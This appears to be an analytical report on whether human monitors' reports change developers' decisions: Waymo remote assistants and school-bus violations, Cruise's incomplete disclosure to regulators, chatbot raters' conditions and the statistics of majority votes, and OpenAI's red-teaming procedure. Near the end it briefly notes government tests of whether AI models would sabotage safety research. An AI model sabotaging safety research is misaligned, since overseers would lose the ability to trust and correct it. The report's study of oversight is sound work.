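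The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wanted the figure mainly as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. It would also help outsiders judge the assistants' mistakes, because someone who learns of a single wrong answer can't otherwise tell whether it was a rare event or one of thousands. If each request took 30 seconds, an invented figure, the 70 or so assistants Waymo has on duty could answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or just under three for each of its 3,000 cars. If they got one answer in 10,000 wrong, also invented, they would give about 20 wrong answers a day at full capacity, or about two if they were busy only a tenth of the time.

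The companies also assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". This is plausible when the software can detect the error, for example if an assistant directs the car into a wall. It is less reassuring when the car has requested help because its software can't interpret the scene, since the software then has little basis for rejecting the assistant's advice.

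### Waymo's school-bus violations

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports no crash. Investigators had not yet determined a probable cause.

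Neither a missing US driver's licence nor a slow connection that delayed the picture seems likely to explain the assistant's error, though Markey's office asked about both. The office was particularly worried about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who do not need a US licence and whose connections have an average delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The NTSB places this assistant in Novi, Michigan, so bringing the work back to the United States would not have prevented this error. A delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter for a stationary car, unless the bus had switched on its lights at that moment.

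By then Waymo had been dealing with school buses for months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release it later blames |
| 22 September | First violation that Waymo attributes to the release |
| 17 October | Federal regulators open an investigation |
| Late October | Austin's school district first contacts Waymo |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix |
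| 5–17 November | Waymo updates its cars |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gives the wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | Regulators announce a review of whether the recall worked |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the original fault. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on.

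Waymo identified the violation of 22 September through "field monitoring", a term that could cover both automatic searches and human review of events. In October its engineers noticed that such violations were increasing and found the cause. The committee decided on the fix 38 days after the first known violation, and Waymo finished installing it 18 days later. Waymo did not mention the school district's complaint in its filing, though the complaint arrived around the time of the decision. The complaint may have made the fix more urgent, but the engineers had apparently started work without it.

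The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. That news also prompted Austin's school district to review video from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that until then its bus drivers had not reported any violations by Waymo cars. Bus drivers don't work for Waymo, but like safety operators they have other things to watch, in their case children getting on and off.

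Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the five are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

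Later violations are harder to excuse. According to the district, a Waymo car passed a bus on 1 December that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Nineteen came in the first 13 weeks of the school year and five in the next eight weeks or so, some of which were school holidays. The fix probably reduced the violations but did not stop them.

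Waymo may have fixed only one of several causes. It linked 12 citations to the August release, but the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the others could have come from a different fault or from wrong advice, as in January. Fixing the rule about blocking buses would not stop a remote assistant from misjudging a bus's lights.

The district and Waymo disagreed most sharply about whether the cars should keep driving in the meantime. The district asked Waymo to keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to the assistant police chief. Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus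 passing* (2025). People break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. But that comparison does not settle whether a company should keep operating a fleet with a known fault, especially when a pause at certain hours would have prevented further violations.

NHTSA is reviewing 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said most of the incidents occurred after the November 2025 fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may reflect real improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the car.

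### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator.

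A contractor Cruise sent to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos. He saw blood two or three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, so he had some idea of what had happened. Staff normally uploaded such pictures to a chat channel, but Cruise told him to bring his phone to its offices. He believed this was to protect the victim's privacy. The pictures were in an incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but it kept no record of who had looked at the pictures. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the contractor's evidence reached anyone that morning, under the definition of reach used earlier.

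The information spread by another route. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message in a channel with 77 employees. He had worked out from data at the remote-assistance centre that the car had moved again after the collision. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again soon afterwards. Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later that day.

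None of the briefers pointed out the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions, but Wood was playing the video from home over a poor internet connection, and at the NHTSA meeting it kept freezing or blacking out. At least two participants recalled that Wood paused it after the impact and never resumed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but did not upload it for the DMV until ten days later.

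Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and coordination more than any plan to deceive. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that left out the human driver. Nobody was responsible for making sure every agency heard all the facts, and two senior officials went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm's finding about intent therefore deserves some caution, but its account of who knew what rests largely on messages written at the time.

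Inside Cruise, the information did reach people who could act on it. At a 12:40 p.m. meeting, safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

The executives were right that they had too little data to show the cars were dangerous, but they also had too little to show that the problem was rare. Cruise had recorded only one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the usual 95% range for the true rate runs from about one injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

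On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless operations everywhere and recalled the systems in 950 vehicles. It had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary after the October collision, and promised to install it before driverless operations resumed. As with Robbie Miller's proposals at Uber, executives first heard the case for stopping from their own staff but stopped only after outside events forced them to.

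### What companies must report to regulators

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting is meant to give the agency facts that a company might not volunteer. In 2023, the order required a company to report a crash that caused injury or property damage if its automated system had been in use within 30 seconds of it. The company had to file within a day, update the report later, and describe events before, during and after the crash.

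Cruise gave this job to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. The paralegal sent the first draft to, among others, a deputy general counsel who considered the car's further movement the "Biggest issue candidly", according to notes from a meeting that morning. Nobody discussed adding it to the draft. Before the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues on Slack for any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news about the incident either, and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise finally described the dragging to NHTSA in a crash report on 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to.

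The order also covers only events that end in a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the notice that opened the October 2025 investigation, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo had identified a violation on 22 September but had no crash to report.

As of 2023, California required companies testing autonomous cars to file annual disengagement reports with the DMV, listing every time the automated system failed and switched off or a test driver had to take over for safety. These reports include near-misses in which the driver intervened, but not mistakes that the driver failed to notice or thought harmless. Publishing the totals also gives companies a reason to discourage takeovers, much as Uber's measures of progress did.

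| Event | Federal crash order | California disengagement report |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver takes over to avoid a pedestrian | No | Yes |
| A test car mislabels a pedestrian but drives past safely | No | No |
| A driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus | No | No |
| A remote assistant gives wrong advice, without a crash | No | No |
| A labeler sees a near-miss in a customer's car | No | No |

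California may learn even less once a company moves from testing to carrying paying passengers. The DMV has a crash form with space for a written description, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to cars on a testing permit. The dragging happened under a deployment permit, so Cruise filed an insurance form with no space to describe what the car did.

### Whether any report led to a fix

Waymo's recall filings offer the best recent evidence of quick action. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Its Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Despite these changes, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The next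 day, the committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June.

So the committee could act within a day and was willing to restrict service over a handful of events without a reported collision. It's unclear why it restricted service over construction zones when Waymo would not pause service over school buses. A freeway restriction may have disrupted service less, since the cars could still use other roads, or the committee may have considered high speeds more dangerous. The filing does not identify who noticed the events. A remote assistant, a passenger or an automatic search could have flagged them, so although the case shows that Waymo responds quickly to some faults, it is not evidence that Waymo acts on its monitors' reports.

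Remote assistants can help in response to an individual crash, but that is different from getting a software fault repaired. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The Cruise case comes closest to a documented example of information from a monitoring centre leading to a repair. Wood used data from the remote-assistance centre, engineers confirmed his conclusion within hours, and Cruise then developed software to keep a car still after such a collision. But Wood relied on the car's recording, not on anything an assistant had reported. Two assistants had noticed important details. One saw the pedestrian land on the car's hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." The other saw that the car was already pulling over. The notes of their accounts come from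 interviews that a Cruise employee held on 10 and 12 October, more than a week after the crash. Cruise had already carried out mass layoffs when Quinn Emanuel learned of the two assistants. One declined to be interviewed and the other did not reply.

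## What content raters can report and what becomes of it

People who rate chatbots judge every answer they see, whether or not it surprises them. This gives developers a huge number of human judgements, so their argument that they learn from monitors in bulk should be strongest here. It is less clear how a rater can tell a developer about one strange or dangerous answer. That depends on what the rating form asks and how much time and money a rater loses by filling it in carefully.

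### A rating task from start to finish

Some of the most detailed public information comes from people who rated Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six of Google's contract workers and on the written instructions they were given.

Raters receive a prompt and one or two answers. One rater, who worked for the contractor Appen, had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. Raters apply Google's six-point guidelines, which cover qualities such as how specific, up to date and coherent an answer is. They also check that the answer contains nothing harmful or misleading, for which they can use what they already know or a quick web search. Google told them they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. They then pick a score on a sliding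 scale, add a comment if there is time, and submit the task. The deadline can be as short as three minutes.

Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes another kind of task, in which raters received a question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned them that answers often misrepresented a source or added information that was not in it. Raters therefore have specific faults to look for, and a developer can count how often they occur.

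On some projects, a second worker then reviews the first worker's work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained instructions for contractors who do this on OpenAI projects. Reviewers write feedback and look for signs that the first worker cheated by using AI. They would be well placed to notice when several raters describe the same fault in the model, but the passages Cox quotes describe their job as checking the workers.

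### What a rater can and cannot record

One of Google's own examples shows how a guideline can keep an error out of the scores. Asked "Who is Michael Jackson?", the chatbot said that his film *Moonwalker* came out in 1983 instead of 1988. In its guidelines, Google called this "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question. That is a sensible way to score helpfulness, since few people asking this want the date of one film. But Google could not use those scores to find out how often its chatbot gets dates wrong.

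Google told Alba that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. If so, the omission was deliberate and may have done little harm. But a rater who spots a wrong dose of blood-pressure medicine while scoring tone still needs somewhere to report it. The raters said they could communicate with Google only through a comments entry on each task, and they did not know where their feedback went.

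Two of the odd answers Alba describes would have been hard to report with a score. In one, a user asked for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, and the chatbot suggested "wagon" and then "WOKE" 42 times. The other began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4, and raters wondered why it appeared in their tasks. If Google had trained its chatbot on a rival's output, its engineers would have wanted to know, but Google denied using data from ChatGPT. There may have been a harmless explanation, since raters could not tell which system had written the answers they saw.

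The table applies the tasks described above to several faults, some of them invented.

| What the rater notices | Effect on the score | What a comment would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is vaguer than the other | Lower | Little |
| A film has the wrong release date | Almost none, under Google's guideline | The correct date |
| A list repeats one word 42 times | Much lower | That the model got stuck, and on which word |
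| A good answer contains a rival chatbot's stock phrase | None | That the training data may need checking |
| Both answers recommend the same dangerous dose | None, if the form asks only which is better | That both are dangerous |
| The same false claim appears in task after task | Lower each time | That the separate cases form a pattern |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A developer can ask raters to score the safety of each answer as well as compare the answers, so that the ratings record when both are dangerous. Patterns across tasks are harder to report, because each comment belongs to one task and no rater sees more than a small part of the total. Some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated that they couldn't give nuanced feedback that could improve the tool.

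Cox reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors on Project Lily read real ChatGPT conversations, rate the responses and write critiques of them. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT does not flatter users too much or present itself as a person. A written critique can describe a fault that nobody expected, though someone must still read it.

### How a majority vote loses a subtle fault

Developers often ask several raters to judge the same answer, then keep the majority's verdict. Google has said that it uses ratings in aggregate, but not how it combines them, so the following figures are invented.

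Suppose five raters independently examine an answer with a subtle fault, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. The probability that exactly *k* of them notice is

C(5, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(5−*k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from five. All five miss the fault with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one notices it 67% of the time. But the probability that three or more notice is 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 6%. In most cases somebody has seen the fault and the vote then discards the observation. The panel even does worse than a single rater working alone, who would catch 20% of such faults.

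Voting has the opposite effect on an obvious fault. If each rater has an 80% chance of noticing it, a majority of five will notice it 94% of the time. Voting raises the chance of catching a fault when each rater is more likely than not to notice it, and lowers that chance when each is more likely to miss it. Adding raters strengthens both effects. With 25 raters, at least one would almost certainly notice the subtle fault, but a majority would notice it less than 0.1% of the time.

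The case for voting is that raters also flag good answers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers have the subtle fault, and each rater wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The developer must decide how many flags an answer needs before an expert spends five minutes reviewing it.

| Flags needed, out of five raters | Faulty answers the expert sees | Good answers the expert sees | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
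| One | 67 | 22,599 | 1,889 hours |
| Two | 26 | 2,257 | 190 hours |
| Three | 6 | 116 | 10 hours |

The majority rule is defensible on these figures because it cuts the expert's work from about a year to little more than a day. But 94 of the 100 faulty answers never reach the expert, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they do. A developer might reasonably tolerate missing clumsy phrasing but not faulty advice about medicines.

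The calculation also assumes that raters miss things independently, which is optimistic when they work under the same deadline and guidelines. If Google tells all five that a wrong date is minor, they will probably all let it pass.

### Keeping the minority's judgement

A developer could set different thresholds for different complaints, requiring three flags for a dull answer but only one for a dangerous dose. This would limit the expensive checking to the cases where a miss matters most. Raters would need a separate field for each type of complaint.

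Developers can also keep every rater's vote instead of only the majority verdict. If four raters approve of an answer and one objects, a model trained on all five votes gets some signal that the answer may be faulty, while a model trained on the majority verdict gets none. Keeping the votes also lets engineers search later for answers that split the raters, or for objections from people with a particular background.

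Another method is to give more weight to raters who have proved reliable on the subject. Suppose one of the five raters in the example is a pharmacist who notices 80% of subtle errors about medicines and wrongly flags only 1% of good answers. She is 80 times as likely to flag a faulty answer as a good one, while an ordinary rater is four times as likely (0.20/0.05). If one answer in 1,000 is faulty and only one of the five raters objects, the chance that the answer is faulty is about 4% if the objector is the pharmacist and 0.2% if it is an ordinary rater. Her lone objection is therefore nearly as informative as a flag from a majority of ordinary raters, which is right about 5% of the time. To use this method, a developer has to know which raters are pharmacists and test how accurate they are.

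Former raters at GlobalLogic describe a less careful way of settling disagreements. In *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, Allison Harbin, who has a PhD in English, told The Christian Science Monitor that the people with the final say on the chatbot's ethics were not ethicists. They also decided how the chatbot should respond to contentious questions when workers disagreed. This arrangement gave no special weight to the expertise for which GlobalLogic had recruited people like Harbin, though an ethicist would not necessarily have settled the disagreements better.

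A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, made a similar complaint to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The worker, a business expert, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. Appeals took managers' time, so managers would instead recommend doing more good work to raise the average. That might raise the worker's score, but it would leave the reviewer's mistake in the data.

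### Deadlines, skipping and pay

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee who had rated for Google for ten years, said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. He said an automated system could lock them out of paid work for days or weeks if they took too long. Releasing too many tasks without rating them could also get them locked out. The safest choice for a rater was therefore to make a quick judgement, even if it might be inaccurate. Google disputed that an automated system flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

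Other contractors' employees describe similar pressure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the respondents. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet estimated completion times. More than 60% at least occasionally escalated or skipped a task because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. One worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a three-hour video for rule-breaking. If the check took ten minutes, the worker said, Telus paid for five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, someone who took twice the estimated time would earn $7 an hour.

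The 87% of survey respondents who were counted as regularly getting tasks without adequate training apparently include everyone who did not answer "never", so some may have got such tasks only rarely. Still, 46% got them several times a week or more.

Uncertainty about the rules may also discourage unusual reports. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, most of them without pay. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, based on documents that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. If an employer measures accuracy by agreement with other raters, a rater who correctly notices a subtle fault will usually be marked wrong. A 97% target allows only three such disagreements in 100 tasks.

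In 2024, Google stopped letting raters skip tasks because the subject was unfamiliar, which took away one of their simplest ways to signal a problem. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters could then skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the task to "someone better".

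The skips had been informative. If 40% of raters skip a question about drug interactions, the developer learns that it needs a pharmacist. A computer can count skips, but the new rule moved this information into raters' notes, which someone has to interpret. Google pointed to a separate benchmark, FACTS Grounding, as a test of accuracy. That is a fair point about how Google measures its model overall, but benchmark questions are chosen in advance, and a rater might have noticed a fault that no benchmark tests for.

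Workloads at GlobalLogic left little time for notes. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, told The Christian Science Monitor that she and a team of four got through 12,000 items in four days. If four people in total worked eight-hour days, each had about 38 seconds per item.

### Contractors between the rater and the developer

The rater's employer is often a company whose main customer is the developer. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such intermediaries. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract. A contractor that dependent on one customer has a reason to deliver ratings on time, and may hesitate to say that the guidelines are confusing or the deadlines unrealistic.

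Raters told Alba that all communication about their new AI work came through their employer, never directly from Google. Google said that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers". US labour officials have not always accepted this kind of argument. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that Google and Accenture must bargain jointly with a group of writers and design analysts, and that Google can contest the ruling in court.

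The reviewing step also depends on contractors' pay. Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, a petition in the name of about 1,800 GlobalLogic raters, complains that people were declining jobs as reviewers and team leaders because the extra responsibility brought too little money. In the raters' own survey, 70% of those who answered a question about promotion said they had received no raise with it. A petition for higher pay will naturally stress the damage that low pay does. Still, if experienced raters turn down reviewing, the people who read others' comments will tend to have less experience or fewer alternatives.

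Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Some of it is justified, since OpenAI's contractors read conversations that can include users' personal information. But the restrictions at GlobalLogic went further than users' privacy required. Workers told The Christian Science Monitor that they were instructed to keep their work on Gemini secret and to leave Google off their résumés. An outside expert who wanted to ask Gemini's raters about a fault would have trouble finding them.

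### What happened to raters who complained

In May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the US Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. His letter raised a concern about how Google and Appen ran the programme, not about a particular bad answer, and it went to people who could not change Bard. He had apparently concluded that the comment box was not a useful place to raise such a concern.

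On 31 May, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, citing "business conditions". The workers doubted this because they had just received emails offering bonuses for longer hours. Minutes before the dismissals, they also received an unsigned non-disclosure agreement, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The union filed charges of retaliation with the NLRB on 14 June, and by 23 June Appen had agreed to reinstate all six with back pay. The quick reversal suggests that Appen did not want to defend the dismissals. It also meant that no judge had to decide why Appen had made them.

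The letter did help get politicians' attention. Stackhouse went to Washington that September, the day two members of Congress led colleagues in writing to Google, OpenAI and seven other companies about the treatment of data workers, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023). Even so, the raters' clearest gains were their jobs and a raise. Google ended Appen's contract the following year, saying it wanted to work more efficiently. Silva notes that this came after the raise, but the timing does not establish that the raise was the reason.

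A similar dispute began at GlobalLogic in February 2025, when Ricardo Levario, a task lead among the more senior "super-raters", circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. According to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), GlobalLogic then introduced a policy for its online social channels and deleted posts about working conditions. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encouraged workers to share memes and jokes but not content that "feels negative" to others. The day after the meeting, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. The Nation reports that the head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning and that Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m.

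GlobalLogic told Levario that he had broken the new policy. The union alleged in its complaint to the NLRB that the company had written the policy in response to him and that his dismissal had a chilling effect on his colleagues. Google responded that the workers were Hitachi's employees and that it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct.

Later that year, more than 200 GlobalLogic contract workers on Google's AI projects lost their jobs, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays Wired's reporting. Workers alleged that the company had dismissed organisers and closed social channels, and two filed complaints with the NLRB. Because so many workers lost their jobs at once, both retaliation against a few organisers and ordinary cost-cutting could have contributed.

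These disputes concerned pay and conditions, and there is no sign that GlobalLogic punished anyone for reporting a fault in Gemini. They could still affect such reports. A rater who has seen a colleague dismissed for being "negative" may assume that complaining about the chatbot is also risky. And when a company closes a channel where raters talk to each other, they lose one of the few places where they could learn that they were all seeing the same fault.

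### What the dismissed OpenAI contractors reveal about the ratings

Developers have some reason to be wary of what raters tell them. In September 2026 Cox reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been dismissed for using AI to do their work. One contractor said people did this "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get dismissed. Another admitted doing it and said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI projects, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

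The practice matters most for faults that the model cannot recognise. A medical rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about an answer that falsely stated ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. If a rater asks the same model whether this is true, the model may well repeat the mistake. If five raters all consult it, their ratings effectively count as one. A strong model might catch more ordinary factual errors than a person with three minutes and a search engine, so the ratings could become more accurate on average while exposing fewer of the faults that the model cannot recognise.

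Some raters are told to do the same thing. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super-rater who helped evaluate Google's AI models, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. Google, which develops Gemini, included the answers in its data. The deadline led GlobalLogic's raters to take this shortcut without breaking any rule, whereas Mercor treats it as grounds for removal.

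Reviewers also check the work of OpenAI's contractors for signs of AI use, such as very fast completion. They are told not to explain their suspicions, because explanations would help cheats hide AI use, but this also leaves honest workers with little information. The rules sensibly bar automated detection tools, which are unreliable, but a reviewer's impression of someone's style can also be wrong. A contractor who cannot find out what looked suspicious has reason to write comments that resemble everyone else's.

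Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably correct when many comparisons are combined. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the better of two answers. If one rater in ten chooses at random and one in 50 deliberately reverses their judgement, the better answer still gets about 67% of the votes.

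Careless ratings can hide reports of rare faults. If one rater in ten picks scores at random on a five-point scale, 10,000 ratings will include about 200 meaningless scores of one. An engineer searching the lowest scores for a single dangerous answer would have to check all 200. Careless raters therefore do the most damage to careful raters' reports, and a developer that has found cheating will be more inclined to dismiss an odd score as more cheating.

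### Content moderators and faults in automated filters

Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. When an automated filter selects the material, each decision also tests the filter. A moderator who approves a post the filter flagged has recorded a false alarm, and the platform can use thousands of such decisions to adjust the filter.

Moderators who see only what the filter flags can correct its false alarms, but they will not see the harmful posts it missed, much as Waymo's remote assistants don't see hazards that the car has failed to recognise. Moderators may also notice a pattern, such as the filter repeatedly flagging photographs from a medical charity. Choosing "approve" each time records the separate errors but not the moderator's explanation for them.

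Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity an unusually clear account of workers reporting an automated tool's faults. Kirk is not a moderator, but her team has to correct an AI tool's output. When the client complained about errors, it wanted the writers to prove that the tool had introduced them. The writers searched each document's version history to find where the errors came from, and Kirk felt that answering such complaints took up a quarter of their day.

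The writers' evidence apparently reached the client, since the client had asked for it. Kirk said the evidence ultimately made no difference, because her team was supposed to correct the tool's errors before the client saw the text. These corrections kept errors out of the finished text, but they also made the tool look better than it was, and the client never had to investigate the errors that the writers quietly fixed.

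The tool did not check all of the roughly 400 style guidelines that the writers followed. Kirk says the guidelines were cut to about 200 in response. The list may well have needed pruning anyway, and Kirk was not a neutral observer, because she feared that the tool would replace her team. If she is right about the reason, someone dropped guidelines because of the tool's shortcomings rather than improving the tool.

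### Whether a rater's comment has changed a guideline or a model

Guidelines change often, and raters' comments may influence some of the revisions. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions commonly went through three or four revisions in quick succession. The fact checker blamed careless drafting, which wasted hundreds of hours of work. But the people trying to follow each version would have been the first to find that it did not work.

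A complaint did stop one assignment, though perhaps only in the US. Accenture had temporarily moved some of the people who wrote sample responses for Bard to reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. After one worker complained to human resources, the project abruptly ended for the US team, according to Alba. Some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard. There is no indication that the complaint changed the chatbot.

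Harbin's work at GlobalLogic got closer to people with authority over the model. The company presented one of her edited responses to Google executives, though she received no credit or promotion for it. Harbin did not say whether the executives changed anything after seeing it. A contractor also has more reason to show its customer a good piece of editing than a list of faults that its raters found and could not fix.

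None of these workers could trace a change in a model to a particular comment. Even if their comments had led to changes, they would have had little chance of knowing, because they did not know which version of a system they were rating or who read what they wrote. A developer could find out whether comments had an effect by checking its own files for whether engineers cited them as a reason for revising a guideline or retraining a model.

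## Whether red-teamers' findings alter release decisions

Engineers can usually reproduce the faults that red-teamers report, and the reports often arrive before release, when the developer can still change or delay the product. Red-teamers should therefore be the monitors most likely to influence a developer's decisions. Developers have also published more about red-teamers' findings than about raters' comments, though they choose which findings to publish.

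### How an engagement runs

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's procedure. Because OpenAI's staff have seen the earliest results, they first decide which risks to test, then recruit people with suitable expertise. Their priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 they focused more on misinformation and bias. The red-teamers can suggest other risks once they join.

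OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to give them, and the choice affects how much weight a finding will carry.

| Version | What testers can learn | Why the developer may discount a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safety measures | What the model is capable of | Later training may already have removed the fault |
| Unreleased model with some safety measures | Whether it refuses what it should | The product will have further protections |
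| Unreleased model with all its safety measures | Whether the protections hold | The live product may also detect and ban abusers |
| Released product | What users actually get | None, but users already have access |

Early findings leave the most time for repairs but are the easiest to dismiss. By the time a product is nearly finished and findings about it are harder to dismiss, the company has probably set a launch date.

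Some outside testers get more access than ordinary customers do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested unreleased versions of two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to find out whether the models would sabotage safety research. AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see how a model behaves without them.

Testers usually record each finding in a set format. OpenAI asks for the exchange with the model, the type of problem, a severity rating and notes on how the tester chose the rating. Such a record is far more informative than a test driver's tag or a rater's score. OpenAI's staff combine the findings and turn some of them into automated tests for later models, so a finding can affect those models even if nobody fixes the current one.

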